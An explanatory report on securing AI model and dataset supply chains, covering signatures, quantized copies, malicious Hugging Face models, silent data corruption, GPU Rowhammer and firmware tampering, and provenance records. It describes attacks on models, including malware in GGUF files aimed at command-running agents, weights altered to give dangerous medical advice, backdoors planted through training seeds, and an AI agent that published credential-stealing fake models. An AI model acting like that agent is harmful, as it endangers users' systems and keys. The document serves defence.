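NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes the catalogue as the first major model-sharing site to offer signatures. Kaggle, a Google site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models automatically during upload. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site used Sigstore to tie each signature to the uploader's account, so model authors did not have to do anything new. *Case Study* describes this as an integration into Kaggle but also as a prototype and an experiment, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle routinely signs models.

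Hugging Face is much larger, with more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets when NVIDIA agreed to buy the company in September 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The most recent count of signatures there appears to be from 2023, in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. Users had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits in the study (a commit is one saved set of changes), or 0.06 per cent. Only 296 of those signatures passed the site's check. Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so the researchers could not find out why the rest failed. These figures do not cover OMS, which did not yet exist.

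There seems to be no published count of signed datasets. OMS can cover datasets, but the adoption reports from NVIDIA and Kaggle are about models. The web datasets described earlier come with digests at best, so a buyer who wants a signed dataset will usually have to ask the supplier for one.

### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Even when a developer signs a model, many people run a version that the signature does not cover. They download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. These copies usually come as GGUF files, often from a third party. A signature from the third party would not show that the copy is faithful to the original.

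A user could check this by quantizing the signed original in the same way and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that no publisher disclosed enough for a user to do so. For 148 repositories, the original weights and any extra data used in quantizing appeared to be available, but no publisher fully recorded the software environment, which can affect how the program rounds numbers.

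Many of the files can still be reproduced if someone supplies the missing details. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories and reproduced one using only the publisher's descriptions. After they added a compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. The setting that gave matching results across their machines barely affected the quality of the one model they tested for this.

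The comparison catches a dishonest third party, but not a developer who designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantizing, because an honestly made copy would then contain the fault too. Larkfield can avoid the third party by downloading the signed original, quantizing it on its own machine and signing the result.

### Valid signatures on harmful files

Even an honest signer may not know that a file is harmful. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a software company, added malicious code to a product update before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update, which had a valid signature. The attackers did not need the signing key, although the Coalition for Secure AI mentions the incident as an example of a leaked one.

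Users can also trust the wrong signer. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described malware that posed as an OpenAI model and stole information from Windows machines. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, and Hugging Face showed more than 200,000 downloads before removing it. If the publisher had signed the fake under its own name, a program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. To reject the fake, the program would also have had to check that the signer was OpenAI.

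### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Two of the models contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and the other three targeted AI agents that can run commands.

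The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading one of the files does not by itself infect a computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later count of 2,807.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The German site found a copy of one model still available from Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, where the page showed 173 downloads. It identified the copy without downloading it, by matching the SHA-256 digest listed on Ollama to that of the malicious file. Larkfield could likewise compare the digests of its stored models with those on published lists of harmful files.

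Five in 3.27 million is a minimum, because the scan looked for particular signs of tampering in GGUF files and could not have found a backdoor in the weights themselves. Signatures from the two accounts would not have exposed the malware, since the accounts' owners put it there. The signatures would have helped only users who accept models from a short list of publishers.

### File formats and scanners

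Choosing a suitable file format can prevent a common attack in which a model file runs an attacker's code as soon as a program loads it.

| Format | Can loading it run code? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, common in older PyTorch models | Yes, unless the loading program restricts it | The code can do anything the user can do |
| Safetensors | No, by design | Harmful weights, or harmful files elsewhere in the folder |
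| GGUF | No, by design | Harmful weights or chat templates, or hidden data in the file |
| Any format that comes with its own Python code | Yes, if the user allows that code to run | The same as for pickle |

Safetensors is stricter than GGUF about extra data, which GGUF loaders ignore. According to Düzgün, the Safetensors loader rejects a file unless the weights fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program. "By design" also holds only if the loading program has no bugs, so Larkfield should keep that program up to date.

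The files that come with a model can contain malicious code even when the weights are in a safe format. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a finding by the security company JFrog that an AI agent had published fake models containing code that steals passwords and keys. One of them had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Larkfield's loading program should not run code that comes with a model unless someone has reviewed it.

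Scanners can search a whole site for files that show signs of malicious content, regardless of who signed them. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI, working with Hugging Face, had examined more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is far more models than the five Düzgün found, partly because the scan included anything suspicious, in many formats, whereas Düzgün counted only models judged malicious.

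Scanners also miss some malicious files. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that the site's scanners did not flag. A scanner apparently did not recognise one of them as a pickle file. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs do not detect the compressed version of the Windows malware. Relying on a clean scan is therefore weaker protection than refusing to load pickle files at all, which Larkfield can enforce with a simple rule.

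Düzgün has released a free scanner that can also rebuild a GGUF file to remove hidden data or a harmful template, leaving the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature no longer matches it. If Larkfield cleans a model this way, it should keep the original for comparison, sign the new version itself and note what it removed.

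## Catching changes in storage, in transfer and at loading

A signed manifest shows Larkfield what each file should contain, but a program still has to compare the files with it, and the result holds only for the moment of comparison. Many mismatches will come from faults rather than attacks, because disks, memory, networks and processors all occasionally alter data without reporting an error.

### Accidents on disks and in memory

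A hard disk detects and reports most physical damage. The failures it does not report are more dangerous. A write can stop halfway and leave a block that is part new and part old. It can go to the wrong location and overwrite other data. The disk can also confirm a write it never made, which leaves the old data in place.

In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues counted such failures across 1.53 million disks in Network Appliance storage systems. Over 41 months from January 2004, these systems found about 400,000 blocks that did not match their checksums. The blocks were on 0.86 per cent of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065 per cent of the more expensive enterprise disks.

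Half of the affected disks had three bad blocks or fewer, but one had 33,000. Bad blocks were often next to each other, and disks in the same system tended to go wrong together. So if one of Larkfield's files fails its check, the team should immediately check everything else on the same storage system.

The systems found about 8 per cent of the mismatches while rebuilding a failed disk from the data on the others. This is the worst time to find one, because the rebuild may need the damaged block. To find errors earlier, the systems read every disk in full, on average about once every two weeks.

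These figures are nearly 20 years old and come from one manufacturer's hard disks, so they are a poor guide to error rates in a modern cloud service. The rate can also depend heavily on a single fault, as a test at the physics laboratory CERN showed (summarised in StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research*, 2007). For five weeks, CERN wrote a 2-gigabyte test file to more than 3,000 machines every two hours and read it back. It found 500 errors on 100 machines, or roughly one for every 5 terabytes written. About 80 per cent came from a bug in one make of disk when used with a particular controller card, which CERN fixed by updating the software on 3,000 drives.

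Storage systems usually keep a checksum next to each block, but this can't reveal a write that never happened, because the old data still matches the old checksum. Network Appliance's systems caught some of these cases by also recording which file each block belonged to. Similarly, if faulty memory flips a bit in a record before the server computes the checksum, the checksum will match the damaged record. A manifest kept elsewhere reveals both faults, provided the team computed the manifest's digests before the fault occurred.

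### Errors in transfer

Data crosses a network in packets of about 1,500 bytes. Each link protects a packet with a CRC, and the internet's main transport protocol, TCP, adds a weaker 16-bit checksum that travels with the packet from sender to receiver. In theory, the CRCs should catch almost all errors before the receiver checks the TCP checksum.

In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, Stone and Partridge examined internet traffic from the late 1990s. Their conference abstract reports that 1 packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links where the CRC should miss only 1 error in 4 billion. The full paper, from 2000, gives a range from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 32,000.

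The CRC missed these errors because they did not happen on the links. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) explains that a network switch checks the CRC of an arriving packet, holds the packet in memory, and computes a new CRC before sending it on. If a bit flips in memory, the new CRC matches the damaged packet. Network adapters can also compute a CRC over a packet that is already damaged. *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (Stone, 2001) quotes a message in which Partridge recalled bad adapters that damaged about 1 packet in 100 after the sender had computed the TCP checksum but before the adapter computed the CRC.

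The TCP checksum also misses some errors, about 1 in 65,536 if they are random. At 1 failure in 30,000 packets, a 20-terabyte transfer of about 14 billion packets would leave about seven damaged packets that neither check had caught. Real errors are not random, so the true number could be much higher or lower. The risk is smaller today because most transfers use encrypted connections, which include a cryptographic integrity check. But that check ends where the encryption ends, which may be at the edge of the cloud provider's network.

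Interrupted copies are a simpler problem, but checking file sizes does not always catch them. Some programs reserve the full space for a file before filling it, so an unfinished copy can have the right size but end in zeros. Larkfield can avoid using unfinished copies by copying each file under a temporary name and renaming it only after its digest matches.

### Checking from end to end

An end-to-end check compares a digest made at the source with one computed where the data is used. Suppose Larkfield's contractor computes a digest of each labelled file as soon as the file is finished, and Larkfield's training program checks the file against that digest on the training machine. The files pass several other checks on the way, each of which leaves a gap.

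| Part of the journey | Check that passes | Damage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's network adapter | CRC on the first link | A fault in the adapter before it computes the CRC |
| Switches along the route | A new CRC on each link | A flipped bit in a switch's memory |
| Connection to the cloud | The encrypted connection's own check | A fault after the cloud server decrypts the data |
| Cloud storage | A checksum next to each block | A write that never happened |
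| Training machine | The storage system's check on reading | A flipped bit in the machine's memory |

The contractor's digest covers all five gaps if the training program computes its own digest from the copy in memory that it is about to use and compares the two. The checks along the way can't replace this final comparison, but they let the equipment resend a damaged packet at once and help the team find a faulty part.

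Two mistakes weaken an end-to-end check. One is computing the reference digest from the copy that arrived, which makes any damage in transit part of the reference. The other is checking a file immediately after writing it. The computer may then read a temporary copy in memory, so the check passes even if the file on disk is damaged. Reading the file from another machine usually avoids this.

### When a processor calculates wrongly

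Silent data corruption also happens inside processors. A chip with a hidden defect may give a wrong answer without reporting an error, and may do so only for certain numbers, when hot, or after years of use.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, a 2021 paper from Facebook (now Meta), describes how engineers traced missing database records to one processor core that computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the whole-number answer is 156. A program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. The same year, *Cores that don't count* reported that Google was finding a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. One core made an encryption error that it reversed when decrypting, so it could decrypt its own output correctly, but decrypting that output on any other machine produced gibberish.

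Training a large model is especially exposed to silent data corruption because it can keep thousands of chips busy for months, and each step builds on the results of the last. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines and on machines known to be faulty. The training loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch most closely, stayed similar. But the weights drifted away from the correct ones, and models trained on different machines converged to different solutions. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the calculation was correct, although the study does not show that the drifted models were worse.

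Some faults are easier to see. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that these faults could cause sudden jumps in the loss, invalid values throughout a calculation, and lasting changes to the weights. Their detector looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked well on models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

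The effect of a fault also depends on where it happens. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors into the training of language models. When the model was processing text, errors did lasting harm if they affected the calculation of how strongly each word influences the others. When the program was calculating adjustments to the weights, an error's location mattered much less than the size of the numbers involved. Protecting the weak points kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. The two models tested had only about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, so the added time for the largest models remains uncertain.

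A file digest cannot reveal any of these errors because the program computes it from output that is already wrong, as with a faulty cleaning script. Rerunning the script would reproduce its error, but repeating the calculation on a different chip will usually give the right answer. If the software gives identical results on healthy machines, Larkfield could therefore repeat a few training steps on a second machine and compare digests of the resulting weights.

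Large training runs allow a comparison that takes less computation, because many machines often hold copies of the same weights. A machine whose digest differs from the others is suspect. However, the machines average their proposed updates before applying them, so if one sends a wrong update, all the copies change in the same wrong way and their digests still match.

A faulty chip can also compute the digest incorrectly, so the team should repeat the check on another machine before treating a mismatch as tampering.

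### How much to check, and how often

Larkfield can check its whole 2-gigabyte dataset in a few seconds, so it should run the full check every night, after every copy and before every training run. A company with a much larger dataset might want to check only a sample.

Suppose someone has altered 10 of a dataset's 10,000 shards. If the company checks a random 10 per cent of the shards, each altered shard has a 90 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 10 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. In general, checking a random fraction *f* of the shards misses all *k* altered ones with a probability of about (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 10, the company would need to check about 37 per cent of the shards, since (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ is about 0.01.

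| Altered shards | Chance that a 10% check misses them all | Share to check for a 99% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 37% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 4.5% |

Sampling is a poor way to find accidental damage. In the Network Appliance study, a typical bad disk had only a few damaged blocks, often next to each other, and these might all fall within one shard.

Sampling may not save much time either. At 2 gigabytes per second, checking 10 per cent of this dataset takes 17 minutes, checking 37 per cent takes about an hour, and checking all of it takes just under three hours. Most companies with that much data could run a full check every weekend. Sampling makes more sense when the dataset is far larger, or when a cloud provider charges for every file it retrieves.

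A company that checks only a sample of its shards should rotate through them. If it checks a different tenth each week, it will check every shard within ten weeks. If it instead picks a tenth at random each week, a single altered shard has a 35 per cent chance of escaping all ten checks.

With a fixed rotation, an insider who knows the order can alter a shard just after its check and restore it before the next. Secretly shuffling the order at the start of each cycle makes this harder, but a shard might then come first in one cycle and last in the next, leaving 19 weeks between checks. The company should keep its backups for longer than that, or it may overwrite the last clean copy before finding the damage.

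### The gap between checking a file and using it

Suppose a branch office checks Larkfield's model at 9:00 and loads it at 9:05. Anyone who can write to the disk could swap the file in between. The gap can exist even if one program does both jobs, because many programs open a file once to compute its digest and again to load it. A safer program reads the file into memory once, computes the digest from that copy and loads the model from the same copy.

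Catching changes at loading is harder when the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. The file normally passes through the main processor's memory first, and something could alter it on the way from there to the GPU. Some systems also load files straight from storage into GPU memory for speed, so the main processor never has a copy to check.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, computes the digests on the GPU after the data arrives. For the largest model they tested, with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of 8.6 gigabytes, it was up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. That would cut the slowest check from about 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. Sentry needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for this model. For datasets, it was up to 180 times as fast.

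Most users would see smaller gains than the 269-fold figure, which is for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, the gain was at most 30-fold on the main test GPU and 52-fold on a faster one. The baseline for models also hashed the data in sequence on a 64-core processor, so splitting the work between the cores would have narrowed the gap. For datasets, hashing is only part of loading and preparing the data, and the whole process became up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for text.

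In these tests, even direct loading from storage ran in a compatibility mode that passes data through the main processor's memory. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people signing and checking the files are honest, that their keys are safe, and that the attacker acts before the data reaches the GPU. Sentry closes the gap between checking and loading, but is not designed to catch someone who alters the model while it is running.

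### Changes in GPU memory

A running model's weights stay in GPU memory for hours or weeks, and a single changed bit can ruin them. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which a few bits set the scale. In one common format, flipping the highest of those bits changes a weight from 0.5 to 32,768.

Bits can flip by accident, but an attacker can also flip them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory cells so often that it disturbs the cells next to them. The attacker never writes to the victim's data, so access controls do not help. *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* (Tom's Hardware) reports that University of Toronto researchers did this on an NVIDIA workstation card. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

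A collapse on that scale is at least easy to notice. Larkfield could give the running model a few claims with known answers every hour and reload the weights if the answers change.

Error-correcting memory is the main defence. It stores extra bits with each group of data bits and can usually use them to correct one flipped bit and detect two. On some GPUs, the owner has to turn error correction on, which slows work slightly and reduces usable memory. Larkfield rents its GPUs, so it should ask the provider whether error correction is on and whether other customers can run programs on the same GPU. Error correction does not stop a program with permission to write to the memory from changing the data, because the memory computes new extra bits for whatever the program writes.

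Attackers can also use flipped bits to take over the computer containing the GPU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two independent teams that did this. Both attacks worked only with the IOMMU off. This component limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, but it is off by default on the affected machines, so the owner has to turn it on.

### Tampering through firmware and drivers

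A server's firmware is the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system and controls the server's components. Much of it can reach memory that ordinary security programs cannot inspect. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Eclypsium, which sells hardware security products. The report lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and connected devices among the parts that could alter a running model. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

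Eclypsium demonstrated such attacks with NVIDIA's help. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and users would not have noticed them. Hourly test questions might not catch changes this narrow.

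*AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (Slupski, 2026) quotes the report's term for the problem, an "integrity gap" between the verified files and the running model. The files on disk never change, so their digests and signatures still match.

The attacker first needs a high level of access to the machine, which would also allow plenty of other damage, such as rewriting the model's answers before they reach the user. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium says the problem is not limited to NVIDIA's products. These claims can both be true, because the protections only help where they are turned on.

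There is other evidence that attackers could get this kind of access. Many servers contain a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. NVIDIA's security team examined controller firmware commonly used in data centres and found 18 vulnerabilities. Whoever runs Larkfield's servers should keep this firmware up to date and make the controllers reachable only from a separate, restricted network.

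Larkfield can also reload its model regularly from a verified file, which removes changes made only in memory. It could compute digests of the weights in GPU memory while the model runs, but a compromised driver could show the checking program a clean copy. Ruling that out requires remote attestation, which provides evidence from the hardware itself.

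## Recording how each dataset and model was made

Suppose Larkfield's nightly check finds that file 412 has changed, and the team restores it from a backup. The team then needs its provenance records to find out which models were trained on the damaged copy, because a digest or signature covers only a single artifact.

### Provenance as a graph

A provenance record lists the inputs and outputs of one step, the process that ran and who was responsible. Together, the records form a graph. W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines three kinds of node. Entities are artifacts, such as Larkfield's labelled files. Activities are processes, such as cleaning or fine-tuning. Agents are the people, organisations and programs responsible for the artifacts and processes.

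Each step's output digest is an input digest of the next step, which links the records into a graph. After two years, part of Larkfield's graph might look like this.

| Step | Process | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelling | Cleaned records | Dataset 1 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning | Dataset 1, downloaded model | Model A |
| 3 | Removing more duplicates | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning | Dataset 2, downloaded model | Model B |
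| 5 | Converting to 16-bit numbers | Model A | Model A-small |
| 6 | Labelling new claims with Model A's help | New claims, Model A | Dataset 3 |
| 7 | Fine-tuning | Dataset 3, downloaded model | Model C |

Suppose Model B recommends paying for a staged collision. The team computes the digest of the weights in use, finds that step 4 produced them, and follows the inputs back through Datasets 2 and 1 to the cleaned records. If every record kept its identifier, the team can find the archived claim or web page it came from. This trace finds every record that could have influenced Model B, but doesn't show which caused the mistake, so the team still has to search them, perhaps for other staged collisions labelled "pay".

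Tracing forward starts from a known fault. Suppose claim 88,213 in Dataset 1 has the wrong label. A program marks Dataset 1, then everything made from it, and so on until it finds nothing new. It marks all four of Larkfield's models, whereas a search for models trained on Dataset 1 would have found only Model A. Model B was probably trained on the same claim, because Dataset 2 is a copy of Dataset 1 with some duplicates removed. Model C was not trained on the claim, but it was trained on labels that Model A helped to choose.

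One missing record can break the trace. If an engineer copies Dataset 1 to a laptop and trains a model there, the graph will not include that model.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests recording each checkpoint as a separate artifact, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its inputs. If a bad file entered halfway through a long training run, the team could then return to the last checkpoint saved before then instead of starting again.

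### What to put in a record

A usable record lets someone else identify everything that affected the result and, ideally, repeat the run.

| Field | Larkfield's entry for Model A | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Input digests | Digests of the dataset's manifest and the downloaded model | Identifies the exact versions |
| Code commit | The training script's commit, and a digest of the script as it ran | Reveals edits that nobody saved to the repository |
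| Environment | Digest of the container image (a packaged set of system files and libraries), driver version, type of GPU | Different software or chips can give different weights |
| Parameters | Learning rate, batch size and number of passes, including default values | Defaults can change between software versions |
| Random seed | The seed, and how the team chose it | Fixes the order of examples and other random choices |
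| Operator | The account that started the run, and the person or AI agent using it | Tells an investigator whom to ask |
| Output digest | Digest of the finished model's manifest | Ties the record to this model |

The seed matters because a dishonest trainer can plant one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier by controlling only the random numbers. A customer who pays for training should therefore choose the seed, or at least agree on how the trainer will generate it.

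Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar list that also includes the rule for sampling the data and a checksum of the training log. The sampling rule is useful because a dataset's digest does not show which part of the dataset a run used. Tan et al. would store the seeds and some other settings only as hashes. This keeps the values out of public view, but nobody can repeat a run without being given the seed itself.

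A record should also contain both the name a user asked for and the exact version that name referred to at the time. If a job runs a script from the "main" branch, the record should include the commit, because "main" may point to a different commit tomorrow. SLSA has separate fields for the two. The program that starts the job should fill them in, since people forget details and may write down what they meant to run rather than what they ran.

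### Binding the record to the exact output

A record in a text file could describe any model. in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how software was made, ties it to a particular one. An in-toto statement has three main parts:

- The subject lists the name and digest of each output.
- The predicate type identifies the format of the claim.
- The predicate contains the claim itself, which here is the provenance record.

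The signature covers all three, so attaching the record to a different model would invalidate the signature. Before a branch office loads Model A, its program verifies the digest and signature. It should also confirm that this signer may make claims for this training platform, and that Larkfield allows the code, inputs and parameters listed in the record.

Programs often skip that comparison, although it is the only check on how the model was made. In SLSA's provenance format, which fits into the predicate, user-supplied settings are untrusted, so verifiers must check them and should reject any they do not recognise.

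SLSA's *Build* defines four levels of protection for the process that produces the record.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes after the run |
| Build L3 | Runs cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | Changes during the run, including by insiders |

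If Larkfield's training script wrote and signed its own record, anyone able to edit the script could also falsify the record. That arrangement would reach Build L1 at best, despite the signature. For Build L2, the company that rents out the processors would have to generate the record itself. Even at Build L3, users have to trust the platform's record, and proving that the recorded run took place requires other methods.

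These SLSA levels were designed for software and leave a gap for AI. Even at Build L3, the list of dependencies needs only "best effort" completeness. A training job that downloads its dataset while running could therefore have valid provenance that omits the dataset. Larkfield should pass the dataset's digest to the job as a parameter, because SLSA requires a complete list of user-supplied parameters at Build L3.

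### Comparing the formats

Several other formats describe how data and models were made, but most of them do not include a signature.

| Format | What it records | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Entities, activities, agents and the links between them | No |
| OpenLineage | Runs of data-processing jobs, with their inputs and outputs | No |
| Data Version Control (DVC) | The command, declared inputs, parameters and outputs of each pipeline step | No |
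| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset's files, fields, permitted uses and history | No |
| C2PA credentials | A file or collection, and the "ingredients" that went into it | Yes |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software in a system | Only if the publisher signs it |
| in-toto with SLSA provenance | One run, with its inputs and outputs | Yes, from Build L2 |

A team can sign a file in any of the unsigned formats or put its contents in an in-toto statement, so whether a format includes signing matters less than where its information comes from. DVC uses the inputs an engineer declared. OpenLineage can record the inputs a job actually read, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) point out in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*.

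Croissant is a metadata format for machine learning datasets. MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind it, added the W3C PROV model in version 1.1 so that publishers can record the history of a dataset, a file or a single record. Sites can generate basic Croissant metadata automatically from existing documentation. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with such metadata, but that figure does not show how many include a history.

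MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes file digests optional but strongly recommends a SHA-256 digest for every file in a versioned dataset. It advises against one for any file that will still change. Publishers should not copy its opening example, where the values labelled SHA-256 have 32 characters instead of 64. A program that checked them would reject the genuine files.

C2PA is best known for signed credentials that show where photos and videos came from, but these credentials can also describe models and datasets. For a fine-tuned model, the credential lists the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. Most datasets cannot hold an embedded credential, so the publisher keeps it in a separate file. One of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1 to hash a model's weights, but new credentials should not use SHA-1.

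An AI bill of materials is an inventory of components that a company can use to find where it uses a component when someone discovers a flaw in it. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. C2PA warns that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can change the checksums in them. It suggests signing the files with a C2PA credential.

Larkfield does not need all seven. It could use OpenLineage to collect each job's inputs, in-toto to sign the result, and a bill of materials to answer customers' questions.

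### Enforcing claims before a model is used

A signed record offers protection only if the program that loads the model checks it. Tan and colleagues propose a check, which they call a promotion gate, that every artifact must pass before training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The gate checks two sets of claims about an artifact. Training claims describe how it was made. Release claims give the information needed to use it safely: its digest and file format, whether it contains code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The gate verifies any signatures, enforces rules on file formats and runs its own scans. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact and saves the reasons.

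Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model with no known signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team can load the model in isolation and sees it start unexpected programs or contact the network, the gate can block it.

The proposal is a four-page position paper with an evaluation plan and no results. Under the plan, an attack step would count as covered if at least one of the gate's rules reacts to it. This measure is generous because a reaction may not stop the attack. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot fully detect backdoors.

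The main practical difficulty is that few publishers sign their models. A strict gate would quarantine most downloads from public sites, and staff who have to release dozens of harmless models a week may stop reading why each one was quarantined. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this burden. Larkfield could begin by enforcing claims only for models it makes itself, because it controls their records.

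### Missing dependencies in 714 pipelines

A gate also needs up-to-date test results. Repeating every test after every change takes a lot of time and computing, so teams reuse a result if nothing it depends on has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined how often teams' dependency lists are too incomplete for this to be safe.

DVC reruns a pipeline step only if its definition, a declared input or a declared parameter has changed, or if an earlier step that feeds it has rerun. Suppose Larkfield's test step declares the model and the test claims as inputs, but not a helper file that calculates accuracy. If an engineer corrects an error in the helper file, DVC will keep the old accuracy score.

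In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected 714 public DVC pipelines with 38,083 commits. For each commit, they worked out which steps DVC would rerun and analysed the code to find the files and settings each step actually used. They counted a result as stale if DVC would have reused it even though one of those files or settings had changed. They also tested stricter rules.

| What triggers a rerun | Steps rerun | Commits with a stale result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
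|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, or any change to an undeclared code, settings or environment file | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's rule saved a great deal of work, but 31 per cent of the pipelines had a stale result at least once. About 4.9 per cent of reused results were stale in steps that test models, compared with 2.8 per cent in training and 2.0 per cent in data preparation. Of the 3,969 Python steps in the latest versions, 54 per cent omitted from their declarations at least one local code file they used.

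Most stale results were probably harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result. One of those 14 was a rewrite of the instructions for AI agents in a benchmark. If that share holds across all the commits, about 1.2 per cent of them reused a result that was plausibly wrong.

Rerunning the code would have given stronger evidence, but only three of the 40 cases tried ran successfully and gave consistent results, and in one of those the output had changed. Many of the others failed because a file or software package was missing, which is a sign of incomplete records.

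The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the pipeline it uses to estimate home values for property tax. Until August 2024, the pipeline did not declare the scripts that its steps ran. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum. The line affected statistics on how fairly the office values homes, but because the script was not declared, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction. The study does not show that the office ever published stale figures.

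Stale results appeared in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards. This is weak confirmation of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's method, although they treat it as independent confirmation. The method flags changes to undeclared scripts, so declaring the scripts was bound to remove those flags.

Checking signatures is not enough. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that checks each test result's signer, age, input digests and intended use. It stopped eight of nine simulated faults and manipulations, including edited results, results borrowed from another deployment, and a stale result with a valid signature and matching input digests. A gate that mainly checked signatures stopped three. Neither gate caught the ninth fault, a missing dependency.

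The most effective remedy was to add each step's imported code to its declared inputs automatically. This reduced the share of commits with stale results from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent, while the share of steps rerun rose by less than two percentage points. Another remedy was to rerun a random 10 per cent of reused steps and declare each missing dependency this exposed, but it removed at most 22 per cent of the stale commits.

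These rates may not apply to companies, because many public projects are coursework or hobbies and a commit is not a release. The analysis also misses files that a program chooses while running, so the true rate in these projects could be higher. Larkfield can avoid relying on declarations by recording every file its training and test jobs open.

### How much detail to keep

A team can log only a dataset's name or keep a history of every record in it. The sizes below assume SHA-256 digests, 8-byte record identifiers and three passes through the data.

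| Most detailed entry | Size for Larkfield's dataset | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name | A few bytes | Which dataset did the model use? |
| Dataset digest | 32 bytes | Which exact version? |
| File digests | 32 kilobytes | Did the model use the damaged file 412? |
| Record digests | 32 megabytes | Did it use claim 88,213? |
| Order of records during training | 24 megabytes per run | Had it seen the claim by a certain checkpoint? |

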